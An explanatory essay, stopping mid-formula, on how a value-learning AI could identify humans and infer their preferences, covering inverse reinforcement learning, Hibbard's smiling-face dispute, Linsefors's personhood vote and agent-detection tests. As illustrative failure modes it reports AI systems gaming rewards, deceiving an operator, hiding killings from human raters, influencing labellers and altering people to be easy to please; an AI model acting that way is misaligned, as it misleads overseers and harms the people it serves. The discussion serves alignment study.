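# How a value-learning system could identify humans and model them as boundedly rational agents

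## What a value learner must know about humans

A value learner is an AI system that works out what people want from evidence, chiefly what they do and say, and then acts on its conclusions. This approach to AI design is called value learning. When programmers write the goal down themselves instead of having the system learn it, the result can go wrong even in simple cases. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, repeat a textbook example of a vacuum robot that is rewarded for the act of cleaning up dirt. The robot earns the most reward by repeatedly dumping the dirt out and cleaning it up again.

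*The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) gives a general reason for such failures. A written goal omits some features of the world, and a powerful optimiser will often push those features to extreme values. For example, an order to cure cancer without harming the patient says nothing about stealing resources or kidnapping people for experiments. Programmers can prohibit only the outcomes they have thought of. Soares cites a case in which researchers set an evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillating circuit. The algorithm used the tracks on its own circuit board as a makeshift radio to amplify signals from nearby machines, an option nobody had imagined.

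His proposed solution borrows from image recognition. Writing a formal test for whether a video shows a cat is nearly impossible, but engineers can train a system to recognise cats. Value learning takes a similarly indirect approach to goals. Programmers specify how the system should learn what people want, and the system learns the specific wants from evidence. It should not adopt those wants as its own. As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out, a robot that watches someone in the morning should learn to bring that person coffee, not to want coffee itself.

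Suppose a household AI orders groceries for a woman named Ana, and its designers want the order to reflect what she wants. Her flat also contains her dog, a thermostat, a photograph of her, and a chatbot that writes messages in her name. Ana says she wants to eat well, and she often buys a doughnut on the way home.

### Ambitious and narrow value learning

How much the AI must learn about Ana depends on how independently it will act. Arbital's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning* describes a spectrum. At the narrow end, the system learns the subgoals a person is pursuing now, such as getting an appointment on Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone, or fixing a bug without introducing new ones. At the ambitious end, it learns the person's preferences over very long-term outcomes well enough to go on pursuing them if the person died tomorrow. In Ana's flat, a narrow learner would learn that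 she likes spinach and wants the delivery before seven, while an ambitious one would learn what she wants from her life, including in circumstances no one has yet faced.

*What is ambitious value learning?* defines the ambitious version more exactly. The AI learns an explicit utility function (a rule that scores outcomes by how much an agent wants them) from human behaviour and then maximises it, so that it can do better for people than they could do for themselves. To examine whether this works in principle, the essay assumes that the designers have unlimited computing power and data, and can even place a person in any simulated environment with false memories. A reader objected that someone with a different past would be a different person with different values, so the simulations could not yield one consistent utility function. The author suggested starting from the person as she is now,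 memories included, but accepted that if the objection holds, any scheme that optimises "the" human utility function has a problem.

The narrow approach avoids most of this. Where Ana's preferences are inconsistent, her AI need only do about as well as she would and make changes she would recognise as improvements. *What is narrow value learning?*, a 2019 essay, placed nearly all the preference-learning research of its day at the narrow end. The argument against stopping there is that a sufficiently capable machine could make much better long-term plans than any human, and a system limited to correcting obvious slips would leave that ability unused. Arbital's partial answer is that people's short-term goals include staying in control of their AI systems and better understanding what they want, so a narrow learner could help them settle the large questions for themselves.

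Anyone who still wants the ambitious version of value learning must predict how a person would value outcomes she has never encountered. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) calls this the value generalization problem. It proposes inferring values from other values as well as from behaviour, since people want many things as means to more basic ones. If Ana likes spinach because she wants to be healthy, the AI can guess how she would feel about a vegetable she has never seen.

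### From wants to behaviour

A utility function need not be anything that Ana could write down. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* sets out, if a person's preferences between gambles meet certain conditions of consistency, there is a function $u$ such that she prefers whichever gamble has the higher expected utility,

$$V(P) = \sum_i p_i\, u(x_i),$$

where the gamble $P$ yields outcome $x_i$ with probability $p_i$. When the function scores single steps instead of whole outcomes, researchers call it a reward function.

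To apply such a function, the AI needs a world model, an account of what exists and how it behaves. Each candidate account is a hypothesis. The function should score what happens in the world, not only what a person sees of it. Soares imagines an operator whose friend must go into hiding. The system could abandon the friend somewhere dangerous, report that all is well, and spend the savings on the operator, who would be pleased with everything she observed. Most people would reject that outcome if they knew of it.

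What the AI can observe is behaviour. A policy is a full description of what an agent would do in every situation, and Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, use the term planner for whatever turns a reward function into a policy. In their notation the planner $p$ takes the reward function $R$ and yields the policy $\pi$:

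$$p(R) = \pi.$$

The planner $p$ contains all of the person's rationality and all of her mistakes. The AI can observe at most her policy $\pi$, and must infer her reward function $R$ from it without observing $p$ directly.

Inverse reinforcement learning is the standard method for inferring a reward function from observed behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed the problem for optimal behaviour, which assumes a flawless planner. On that assumption, Ana's doughnut purchase is good evidence that she wanted a doughnut more than anything else on offer. But a reward function that favours health, combined with a planner that gives in to temptation in front of a bakery window, explains the purchase equally well.

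Armstrong and Mindermann prove that behaviour alone does not determine the reward function, and they argue that preferring simpler explanations does not solve the problem. The usual measure of simplicity is description length, also called Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces an object. This length depends on the programming language. A thermostat's policy has a short description (heat the room when it is below 20 degrees), while Ana's has a very long one.

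The idea that people fall short of perfect planning for good reasons comes from Herbert Simon, a political scientist who won the Nobel Prize in economics. The economic theory of his time assumed an agent that knew all its options, foresaw their consequences perfectly, and could compute the best one. In 1955 Simon proposed replacing this agent with one limited to the information and "the computational capacities that are actually possessed by organisms" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). He used the term "bounded rationality" for pursuing goals with limited knowledge, memory, time and computation. People with such limits rely on rules of thumb, and they often "satisfice", or settle for an option that is good enough. *Bounded Rationality*, a short historical entry, gives the example of a shopper who buys the same acceptable jam every month without exploring the others. A value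 learner would be wrong to treat each purchase as proof that she prefers this jam to all the others. Formal models of bounded choice try to build such limits into the planner.

### Two questions

Soares sketches a design he calls "do what I mean". The designers mark out part of the AI's world model as the model of the operator, then define explicit rules for extracting preferences from that part. The first step requires a way to identify which things in the world are the humans, and the second requires a way to infer their preferences from what they do.

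The first is harder than it sounds because other things in the flat share some of Ana's features. The dog has a brain, pursues food and comfort, and has preferences. The thermostat acts to bring the room to a set temperature. The photograph shows Ana's face, and the chatbot has her name and perhaps her turns of phrase. A rule for finding humans must pick out Ana and reject the other four. It should also recognise a visiting friend as human without mistaking him for the user, the person whose preferences the AI is meant to serve.

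An AI with a perfect model of human choice, including every bias, could still fail by misidentifying whose behavior it is observing. Suppose a chatbot tuned to be agreeable accepts every dinner invitation that reaches Ana's inbox. If the AI takes those replies for Ana's choices, it will conclude that she loves company and fill her calendar. A thermostat may mislead the AI even more. It pursues its one goal without lapses, so a model that looks for consistent pursuit of a goal will fit the thermostat better than it fits Ana.

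An AI that knows exactly who Ana is will still misread her preferences if it assumes that she always chooses what she most wants. It would treat the three doughnuts she eats each week as evidence that she wants doughnuts, and order more. Accurate predictions would not reveal the mistake. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model may predict this person's smoking very well and still fail to identify what the person values.

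Each of the two errors can also make the other harder to detect. If the chatbot answers a bakery's promotion and orders a dozen doughnuts in Ana's name, the AI's record will show Ana saying one thing and doing another. A model that allows for human weakness will attribute the order to weakness of will, even though Ana never placed it. The more kinds of irrationality the model allows, the more easily it can explain away evidence that it has been observing the wrong thing.

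### The human as a given

Most formal work takes up only the second question and supplies the human in advance. Daniel Dewey's 2011 proposal, which defined value learners as a class of agent, shows how this happens. Dewey started from an AI that maximises one given utility function and replaced that function with a pool of candidates, each with a probability. Sotala (2015), in *Desiderata for a model of human values*, summarises the rule: the agent takes the action with the highest expected value, averaged over the pool. In simplified notation, with $E$ for the evidence so far, the agent picks

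$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_U P(U \mid E)\; \mathbb{E}[\,U \mid a\,].$$

Suppose the pool for Ana contains two candidate utility functions, one that favours health and one that favours doughnuts. A delivery of vegetables scores 10 on the first and 2 on the second, while a box of doughnuts scores 1 and 10. If the AI gives the health function a probability of 0.7, vegetables have the higher expected score, 7.6 to 3.7. If it gives that function a probability of only 0.2, doughnuts do, 8.2 to 3.6. The AI's choice therefore depends on the probabilities, which the rule takes as an input. Sotala calls the proposal a reasonable starting point but a very general one, because it includes no criteria that the AI or anyone else could use to judge whether a candidate utility function is correct.

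The formula leaves open more than the choice between health and doughnuts, because it does not include Ana at all. A designer could add a third candidate that scores outcomes by how close the room stays to 20 degrees and count the thermostat's behaviour as evidence for it, and the agent would maximise the average as before. Someone must therefore build the connection between the evidence and Ana into $P(U \mid E)$.

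Later frameworks specify more of the interaction but still assume that the human has already been identified. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define a game between a human who knows the reward function and a robot that does not, in which both receive the same reward. The human can therefore teach and the robot can ask questions, which older methods left out. The definition also lists the human's possible actions, and the robot knows that the human took each action it observes. Armstrong and Mindermann go further and assume that the AI knows the human's entire policy from the start. This assumption suits their purpose because it lets them show that inferring preferences remains difficult even when the AI has the right person and perfect data about her.

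A commenter on *What is ambitious value learning?* noticed this omission, objecting that "Pointing at what the 'human' is is hard", alongside several complaints about reading values from behaviour. The essay's author replied that the next four posts in the series would make most of the same points, but not that one. A much broader survey suggests that the omission persisted. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 172 papers published up to November 2023 and found that definitions of value alignment were often shallow or missing. None of the six themes it identified, as described in the review, is about how a machine finds the humans in its world model; the closest covers how designers come to understand a system's stakeholders.

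For a narrow task the omission may do little harm, because an engineer can make up for it by hand. The grocery AI can treat whatever comes from Ana's account as Ana's, and this will work until the chatbot starts to use the account. An ambitious learner cannot rely on such a label for long, since its world model will change as it learns. Soares asks that the part marked as the operator keep referring to her while the system goes from treating her as a simple reward function to treating her as a changing part of reality, made of cells, which consist of atoms, which arise from quantum fields. A description at that level contains no account names, so the AI needs another way to tell which atoms are Ana.

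## Defining humans by labelled examples

The most direct way to tell an AI which atoms are Ana is to point at her. An engineer collects recordings of people, dogs, thermostats and statues, labels each one human or not human, and leaves the AI to work out what the human examples have in common. Philosophers call this an extensional definition, which conveys a concept through examples instead of explaining it in terms of other concepts, as a dictionary does.

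Linda Linsefors, in *Extensive and Reflexive Personhood Definition*, gives several reasons for optimism about defining humans by labelled examples. The approach is close to supervised learning, in which a program learns from labelled data, so it can draw on progress in that field. Examples can convey knowledge that people cannot put into words. They also do not depend on one way of dividing the world into things, so a recording of Ana is still a recording of Ana if the AI switches from modelling objects to modelling atoms. The main obstacle, as Linsefors notes, is that no set of examples is ever complete, so the system needs new ones for as long as it runs.

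To build a value learner this way, the designers first label examples as human or not human. The AI can then train a classifier to sort camera images or other sensor data into these two categories, or search its world model for an object or pattern that would explain the labels. Finally, the designers connect the preference learner to the result, so that the AI treats the behaviour of whatever it found as evidence about what people want.

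### What the labels attach to

Suppose the designers take ten thousand frames from a camera in Ana's kitchen and label a frame "human" whenever she is in it. They mean to teach the AI about Ana, but the labels also fit a concept that describes only the camera's images, such as "an arrangement of pixels typical of Ana's face". A photograph of Ana can produce the same arrangement, so an AI that learned this concept would count the photograph as a person. It might then infer that the photograph wants to hang on the wall because it stays there.

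The designers can add frames showing the photograph, labelled "not human". That rules out motionless faces, but a tablet playing a video of Ana would still count as human. More examples can never rule out the concept "whatever the designers label as human", because it fits every label by definition. An AI that learned this concept could do well by influencing how the designers label things.

The number of rivals is enormous. Yudkowsky, in *Magical Categories*, counts them for black-and-white images 256 pixels on a side. Such an image has 65,536 pixels, so there are $N = 2^{65536}$ possible images. Every way of dividing those images into positive and negative cases is a possible concept, which gives $2^N$ concepts. Each new labelled image halves the number that remain, so ten thousand labels leave

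$$2^{\,N-10000}.$$

The labels therefore do very little to determine which concept the system learns. That depends mostly on the learner's inductive bias, its built-in tendency to prefer some concepts over others, which is not guaranteed to match what the designers intended.

Yudkowsky illustrates the danger with a story that he warns may not be true. Researchers working for the US Army trained a neural network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks and 50 of empty forest. The network then correctly sorted all 100 photographs they had held back for testing. In the Pentagon's own tests it did no better than chance, because the researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the forest on sunny ones, and the network had learned to recognise the weather. The researchers' test had not exposed the mistake because the held-back photographs had the same weather pattern.

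A search of the world model looks more promising than a classifier, because it can return Ana herself instead of a pattern of pixels. But it faces what John Wentworth, an independent AI alignment researcher, calls the pointers problem. As in Soares's story of the friend in hiding, people care about more than what they observe. Wentworth stresses in *The Pointers Problem* that they can only infer most of the things they care about. In statistics, a latent variable is a quantity that one infers instead of observing. In Wentworth's simplified picture, a person chooses actions to maximise $\mathbb{E}[u(X)]$, where most of the variables in $X$ are latent in her own model of the world.

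The AI's model of the world differs from the human's. The pointers problem is to specify which variables in the AI's model, or in the world, correspond to the variables in the human's model, and what "correspond" means. Some of the human's variables may have no counterpart. Wentworth's example is a person who values the happiness of ghosts. The AI takes on this person's mistakes if it adopts her model, but what she values may be undefined if the AI keeps its own.

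"Human" is also a latent variable, in this case one in the designers' minds. They infer that Ana is a person from how she looks, moves and talks, and their labels record that judgement but not the variable itself. Wentworth describes what can happen when an AI works only from such judgements. The AI shows people pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. People rank a world low if they notice mass graves in the pictures, but they miss killings that the pictures don't show, so the AI learns to keep killings out of the news.

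### The dispute over smiling faces

The best-known argument about learning from labelled humans began with Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin. In *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001), he proposed giving intelligent machines an innate love of all humans. He distrusted fixed laws like those Isaac Asimov wrote for his fictional robots, because a clever enough machine would look for loopholes. Engineers would instead train simple machines to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language, then hard-wire the trained recogniser into more intelligent machines as the source of reward. The same examples would therefore have to teach the recogniser both what a human is and when one is happy.

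An early objection from Yudkowsky appears in a 2003 mailing-list exchange. *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (Hibbard, 2003) quotes him as saying that a recogniser trained on labelled examples would accept quintillions of tiny manufactured mannequins just as readily. The machine would seem to work until it had the power to replace people with mannequins. In a later version of the objection, the machine fills the galaxy with molecular pictures of smiley faces.

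Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, found this objection absurd. He wrote that even simple neural networks can learn to tell a tiny smiley face from a human face, and that the objection requires a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to make the same distinction.

In reply, Yudkowsky separated telling two things apart from deciding which category they belong to. Any program can tell that two photographs differ by comparing their pixels, but that comparison does not settle whether a molecular smiley face counts as a smile. Suppose the training data contain three smiles as positive examples, and some frowns, cats, a boat and a car as negative ones. The labels fit a concept of "smile" perfectly whether or not it includes molecular smiley faces. People find it obvious that these should be excluded because they know what they want the machine to do, but the labels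 do not contain that knowledge.

Hibbard was right that a superintelligent machine would not mistake a smiley face for a person. It could probably even predict that people would reject the substitution. But in the 2001 design its reward depends on the recogniser rather than on people's judgement, so this prediction would not affect what it did. Adding mannequins and smiley faces to the negative examples would deal with those two cases, but a powerful optimiser would still search for others that the designers had left out.

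Yudkowsky also objected that even with a perfect concept of a human smile, Hibbard's machine could fix people's faces into permanent smiles. Hibbard (2012) eventually conceded a similar point in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, admitting that the machine would alter humans to make them easier to satisfy. He calls the smiley-face argument moot now that he has acknowledged the real error. But altering people's faces is a different failure from building mannequins, because the machine has correctly identified the humans and mistreats them. Correcting that fault would not stop a machine from mistaking mannequins for humans.

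### Humans inside the learned world model

Hibbard's later designs partly address the first fault because they define the AI's goal in terms of its learned world model instead of its sensor data. Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) demonstrates the idea in a toy world with three hidden yes-or-no variables. The agent has two sensors, each showing a different variable, and its goal is to match the third. It first learns a model with three variables, then defines its goal in terms of the one that neither sensor shows. It can also overwrite its own sensor readings, but it gains nothing by doing so because it isn't trying to match those readings.

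Hibbard suggests that in the real world, designers could specify a person by name and address, a physical description, images and recordings. The agent would look for the structure in its model that fits this specification. He assumes that some algorithm can do this matching but does not describe one. He acknowledges that a specification may match nothing, or several things. The toy world avoids this problem because exactly one variable is hidden from both sensors. In Ana's flat, the name and turns of phrase would also fit the chatbot, and the images would also fit the photograph.

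Hibbard, in *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, a 2012 paper, supplies the humans as an explicit list. The design has two stages. A first agent only watches, while many separate surrogate agents each talk with one person, and from these observations it builds a world model. A second agent then acts in the world. To evaluate a possible future, it shows that future to the simulated version of each listed person and asks for a rating between 0 and 1. Leaving out a function that gives extra weight to the least satisfied, the score of a future $z$ is

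$$U(z) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d \in D} u_d^{\text{now}}(z),$$

where $D$ is the list and $u_d^{\text{now}}$ gives the rating of person $d$ as that person is today.

Both the list and the ratings are fixed at the present. Suppose that Ana and her friend are the only people on the list and each rate some future at 0.5, so its score is 0.5. If the AI could add eight new beings who rate everything at 1, the score would rise to 0.9 with no benefit to Ana or her friend. Fixing the list prevents this because the new beings' ratings aren't counted. Using today's ratings similarly removes the incentive to alter people so that they become easy to please.

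Questioning the simulated Ana also lets Hibbard avoid searching for her inside the model. Hibbard (2014) points out that nobody needs to understand how the model's inner workings explain her behaviour, because the second agent talks to the simulated Ana through the same channel the surrogate used with the real one. But this defines Ana as whatever answers on her channel, so if her chatbot answered some of the surrogate's questions, the simulated Ana is a blend of Ana and the chatbot. In *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI*, Hibbard argued that human values are part of the world, so a sufficiently good world model will include them. That may well be true, but the AI would still need to find those values in the model.

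A permanent list would exclude everyone born after the system starts. Hibbard therefore asked in 2012 whether the agent should update the list by adding anyone the current members agree is human. He saw risks in letting the goal evolve and left the question open. Some people on the list, such as young children, cannot judge futures, so the 2014 version uses ratings from their simulated parents or guardians.

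### Persons who decide who is a person

Linsefors bases her definition on a similar rule. She assumes that a person is a process that can be modelled, at some level of description, as an agent with beliefs and preferences. Other things may also fit that description, so the AI needs help choosing among them. Its designers give it a crude initial detector, such as a face-recognition program or one particular person it can question. They also build in the assumption that persons are better than chance at recognising other persons. The AI then asks the persons it has already identified who else is a person, and accepts those whom most of them recognise. It has a motive to keep asking because its goal is to serve the preferences of all persons.

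Linsefors herself points out that this is unsafe. People disagree about who counts, and the AI might settle on a small group whose answers happen to agree, such as a cult whose members believe that only they are real. For any set of persons $S$, let $F(S)$ be everyone whom a majority of $S$ accepts. The procedure stops when

$$S = F(S).$$

More than one set can satisfy this equation. Suppose three people in a group of ten belong to the cult and accept only each other, while the other seven accept all ten. The full group is stable because everyone in it has at least seven votes. The cult is also stable because each member has the votes of all three. An AI that started by questioning a cult member would end with three persons, and one that started with anyone else would end with ten. Linsefors also worries that someone could write many simple programs that agree with their author and then persuade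 the AI that the programs are all persons.

Linsefors's starting assumption excludes embryos before any vote, because they have no beliefs or preferences to model. She distinguishes caring about something from regarding it as a person, and if enough people care about embryos, the AI will protect them for those people's sake. Anyone who thinks an embryo is a person will object that the definition settles the dispute in advance. The exclusion makes some practical sense for a system that learns preferences, since an embryo does nothing from which to infer them. But the definition doesn't specify when a growing child begins to qualify.

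A brain emulation is a computer program that reproduces how a particular brain works. It has beliefs and preferences, and Linsefors expects the category of persons to expand over time to include such programs. Whether it does depends on a vote among those already accepted as persons. If only 450 out of 1,000 persons accept emulations, an emulation of Ana is excluded, even if it remembers her life clearly. If 550 accept them, it is included. It could then make 2,000 copies of itself, and if these were also accepted, they would hold a majority in every later vote. This resembles the attack with fake persons, except that nobody has faked anything.

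Now suppose Ana replaces her brain with electronics piece by piece over twenty years, until most people no longer regard her as human. Linsefors gives a rule for admitting members but none for removing them. Ana keeps her membership if it is permanent, but she could lose it if the AI repeats the vote, even if she is as articulate as ever. A commenter on the post warned that the AI could also modify people itself, so that they want things that are easy to provide. These altered people would still have votes. Hibbard's design would instead ignore their new wishes and judge the change by what they had wanted before, but it would also ignore honest changes of mind until it learned people's values again.

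### Why new cases call on values

More recordings of people alive today would not settle any of these cases. Robert Miles, in *Learning Extensible Human Concepts Requires Human Values*, gives an argument for why. His target is Eliciting Latent Knowledge, a proposal for getting an AI to report truthfully what it knows. Its designers hoped to avoid teaching the AI human values. The AI would learn only human concepts, from factual questions such as whether a diamond is on its pedestal, and people would use its answers to judge plans by their own values. Miles's reasoning, developed in conversations with Alex Flint and others, runs as follows:

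1. The training data contain only value-neutral questions and their true answers.
2. The AI may propose plans that lead to situations far outside those data, where people's present concepts break down.
3. People who meet such situations revise their concepts.
4. How they revise them depends on their values.
5. The training data contain no information about those values, by design.

An AI could therefore learn all current human concepts accurately and still fail to predict how people would extend them to something new.

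The fourth premise needs the most support, and Miles asserts it without proof. Some extensions do not seem to involve values. An entomologist can decide whether an unfamiliar insect is a beetle by examining its wings. Personhood supports his premise much better. Yudkowsky had made a similar point with Terri Schiavo, an American woman with severe brain damage whose life support became the subject of a long legal dispute. Pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece could not teach an AI whether switching off her life support was murder. Nobody in ancient Greece kept breathing with such severe brain damage, so the people labelling the pictures would not have needed the moral considerations that her case raised.

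If Miles is right, a value learner faces a circular problem, because it must identify humans to learn their values but needs those values to decide who is human. This is probably less serious than it sounds, since nobody doubts that Ana is human. The AI can learn from her and billions of other clear cases, then use what it has learned to predict how people would classify an emulation. Miles's argument applies only to data from which someone has deliberately removed the values. But people extend the concept of a human to new cases differently, so the AI would still need a rule for whose judgment to follow. Linsefors's majority vote is one such rule, with the weaknesses already described.

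A reply to Miles's post identified the difficulty as an old one, the "Alien Concepts problem". It compared the problem to defining logical counterfactuals, which concern what would follow if some mathematical truth were false. In both cases, according to the reply, people want the concept mainly for planning, so a definition has to take account of what they want.

### The case for natural abstractions

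Real learners do not treat every division of the images as an equal candidate, the way Yudkowsky's count does, and the world may make some divisions much more useful than others. This idea underlies Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis, part of the research plan for understanding agency that he discusses in the AXRP podcast interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022). According to the hypothesis, most of the detail in any part of the world has no effect far away, and a small summary captures the detail that does. To predict what happens across town this evening, it helps to know that Ana is at work and will be hungry by seven, but the positions of her molecules add almost nothing. If many kinds of minds arrive at the same summaries, an AI should form concepts that resemble human ones without being taught them.

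Wentworth gives the example of trees, where examining one tells an observer something about the others, and an alien with a very different world model could notice this. The same holds for humans. A surgeon who has studied one heart knows roughly what to expect of the next, and someone who has watched one person shop can make guesses about another. An AI that already had the concept of a human would need only a few examples to attach the right label to it. The AI would not need a sharp boundary for the concept, since a cluster of similar things can have a definite centre and spread even when some cases at its edge are hard to classify.

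This answers most of the worry about Ana's flat. Her photograph, thermostat and chatbot share so little of the human pattern that a learner with good concepts should exclude them, and her dog belongs to a neighbouring cluster. The hypothesis helps less with the cases that are hard for Linsefors's definition. Humans share both a biology and a way of thinking and acting. Nearly everyone alive today has both, so present-day labels mostly fit both patterns. But an embryo fits only the biological pattern, and an emulation of Ana fits only the other. Both patterns are natural, so naturalness gives the AI no reason to choose one over the other. Miles's argument applies to that choice even if the hypothesis is true.

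Whether machines arrive at human concepts is an empirical question. In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024) tested how much it would help if they did. They asked people and several language models how similar described actions were to one another, and measured how closely each model's answers matched people's. They then gave an agent a fixed set of similarity judgements and had it learn people's moral ratings by trial and error. In each of 1,000 rounds, the agent chose one of ten actions drawn at random from a set of 50, and received a reward based on the human rating of its choice. Agents with more human-like similarity judgements learned the ratings faster, took fewer harmful actions while learning, and generalised better to actions they had not tried. The pattern held for ten kinds of value judgement, including honesty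 and fairness.

In their mathematical analysis, misjudging how a new action resembles the familiar ones does more damage than misjudging how the familiar ones resemble each other. By analogy, an AI could understand the people in its training data very well and still make a serious mistake about an emulation if it misjudged how much the emulation resembles them.

These results support the claim that shared concepts would help, but they do not show that machines acquire such concepts unaided. Wynn and colleagues cite several studies in which modern models failed to develop human-like representations on their own, which is evidence against a strong version of Wentworth's hypothesis. The experiments also concerned the moral similarity of actions, not the concept of a person, and they used models from 2024 or earlier, which are much less capable than those of 2026.

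## Telling agents apart from other things

An AI could also look for humans without labelled pictures, by first searching its world model for agents and then working out which of them are human. This could help it tell Ana from her photograph, because Ana wants things and acts to get them, and the photograph doesn't. The AI would need a test for agency that doesn't use faces or bodies.

### Dennett's intentional stance

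The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three strategies for predicting what a thing will do. In the physical stance, an observer applies the laws of physics to the thing's parts. In the design stance, the observer relies on what the thing is for, and expects an alarm clock to ring because people build it to do that. In the intentional stance, the observer treats the thing "as if it were a rational agent" and predicts that it will do whatever would satisfy its desires if its beliefs were true. Someone who knows that Ana is hungry and thinks there is soup in the kitchen can predict, without knowing anything about her molecules, that she will go there.

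*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three of Dennett's examples. Newton's laws explain why a falling stone follows a parabola, which describing the stone as wanting to reach the ground would not. For AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, the goal of winning is very simple to state, whereas a mechanical description of the network that chooses its moves would be a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers. Dennett regards the thermostat as the simplest artefact that can support the intentional stance.

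Whether the stance is useful depends on who is predicting. A being that could calculate the motion of every molecule in the flat would never need to credit Ana with desires, but she would still be an agent. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) therefore proposes a test based on a system's physical workings instead of a comparison of predictions. (A POMDP is a decision problem in which the agent cannot see the full state of the world.) A system passes if its workings are consistent with its having beliefs about the hidden state and choosing the best action given those beliefs.

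Consistency alone excludes very little. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) interpret a system by imagining an environment it might believe it is in and a goal that may or may not come about there. The interpretation is permissible if the system's behaviour maximises the chance that the goal comes about. They prove that every system has at least one permissible interpretation, though it may be trivial. Ana's photograph has a trivial one in which the goal is certain to come about whatever the photograph does, so hanging still maximises the chance of success.

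Their results also show that when an agent has unlimited memory, an observer who has found permissible beliefs and goals for it can update them by a version of Bayes' rule as the agent learns more, and the result will still fit. This can fail when the agent's memory is limited. If Ana has limited memory, an observer may find beliefs and goals that fit her perfectly on Monday, but updating them this way may not produce a fit on Tuesday.

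### Comparing agent and device explanations

Orseau and colleagues deal with trivial interpretations by making two families of explanation compete. A device explanation describes behaviour directly, as a rule for turning inputs into outputs. An agent explanation names a goal and assumes that the system pursues it, with some rate of error. Let $M_d$ be the average probability that the device explanations gave to the behaviour the system actually showed, and $M_g$ the same for the agent explanations. If the observer starts with even odds, Bayes' rule gives

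$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behaviour}) = \frac{M_g}{M_d + M_g}.$$

A test of this method used a yellow triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The devices were rules for reacting to the square ahead and the previous move, while the agents were planners heading for one of the balloons. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds were more than 200 million to one in favour of a device. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, they were about 940 to one in favour of an agent. In another trial, the odds were nearly 100,000 to one in favour of an agent, even though the triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon when 36 would have been enough.

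In one trial, the triangle set off towards one balloon but turned to another before arriving. When the agents could have only one goal per journey, the device explanations fitted about a trillion times better than the agent explanations. Orseau and colleagues then let the agents switch goals occasionally, and the same journey favoured an agent by hundreds of trillions to one. People often change their minds, so an AI that expects an agent to keep one goal for a whole journey could classify Ana as a device, like the thermostat.

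The devices in these trials could only react to what was in front of them. If the devices instead included every possible program, with shorter programs counting for more, they would include a general planning program with a goal attached. If the planner took 10 bits to write down (a real one would take more), every agent explanation would have an equivalent device only 10 bits longer. No behaviour, however purposeful, could then favour an agent by more than $2^{10}$, or about 1,000 to one.

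Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising programs for their running time, so that a planner described as a device receives a large penalty. But explanations that treat a system as an agent are still not penalised for the time spent planning, so everything may start to look like an agent. To compensate, they suggest doubling the penalty on the length of the goal. That may work, but the factor of two has no justification in the theory.

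### Changing what actions do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) raises two further objections to this comparison. If a system makes only one yes-or-no choice, a description of its behaviour is already too short for naming a goal to shorten it. An observer who considers only what a system actually does can also mistake an accident for a purpose. For example, a rock may happen to be the ideal shape for blocking a pipe, but it is not trying to block anything.

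Their own test is whether a system would act differently if its actions had different effects. The rock would not adapt if the pipe were wider. A profit-maximising firm would change its prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

They illustrate the test with a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right, but the floor is icy and it slips the opposite way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

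$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.7,$$

against 0.3 if it chooses left. Now an experimenter moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and gives the mouse enough trials to notice. A mouse that wants cheese will start choosing left. It will also change direction if the cheese stays put but the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse usually slides the wrong way.

A further experiment can identify what the mouse wants. If the experimenter gives it cheese wherever it ends up, the mouse stops adjusting to the ice, which shows that it cared about its position only as a means of getting cheese. A value learner must make the same distinction to tell whether Ana goes to the bakery for the doughnuts or for the walk.

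Kenton and colleagues turn such experiments into an algorithm, and prove that it correctly identifies agents, their decisions and their goals under certain assumptions. One assumption is that every agent chooses optimally in every situation the experimenter creates, which no human does. Another is that no two agents share a goal. When the researchers apply the algorithm to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' game between a human and a robot, it assigns all the decisions to a single agent. This limits the method's use in value learning, because the designers want the AI to have the same goal as Ana, and the closer they come to achieving that, the less the method can separate the two.

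The AI also could not run this test just by watching Ana. It would have to change how her world works and make sure she knew about the change, or else use its world model to predict her response. If a bus route changed and Ana had not heard, she would keep waiting at the old stop, and an AI that overlooked her ignorance would conclude that she did not want to catch the bus.

### Kosoy's agency measure

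Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, has proposed an agency measure, a number for how well a system's behaviour is explained as the pursuit of a simply described goal. Kosoy intends it for a protocol in which an AI must find its user among all the agents in its world. The measure assigns to a policy $\pi$ the score

$$g(\pi) = \sup_{U,M}\Big( \min_{\pi' :\; \mathbb{E}^{\pi'}_{M}[U]\, \ge\, \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{M}[U]} K(\pi') \;-\; K(U,M) \Big).$$

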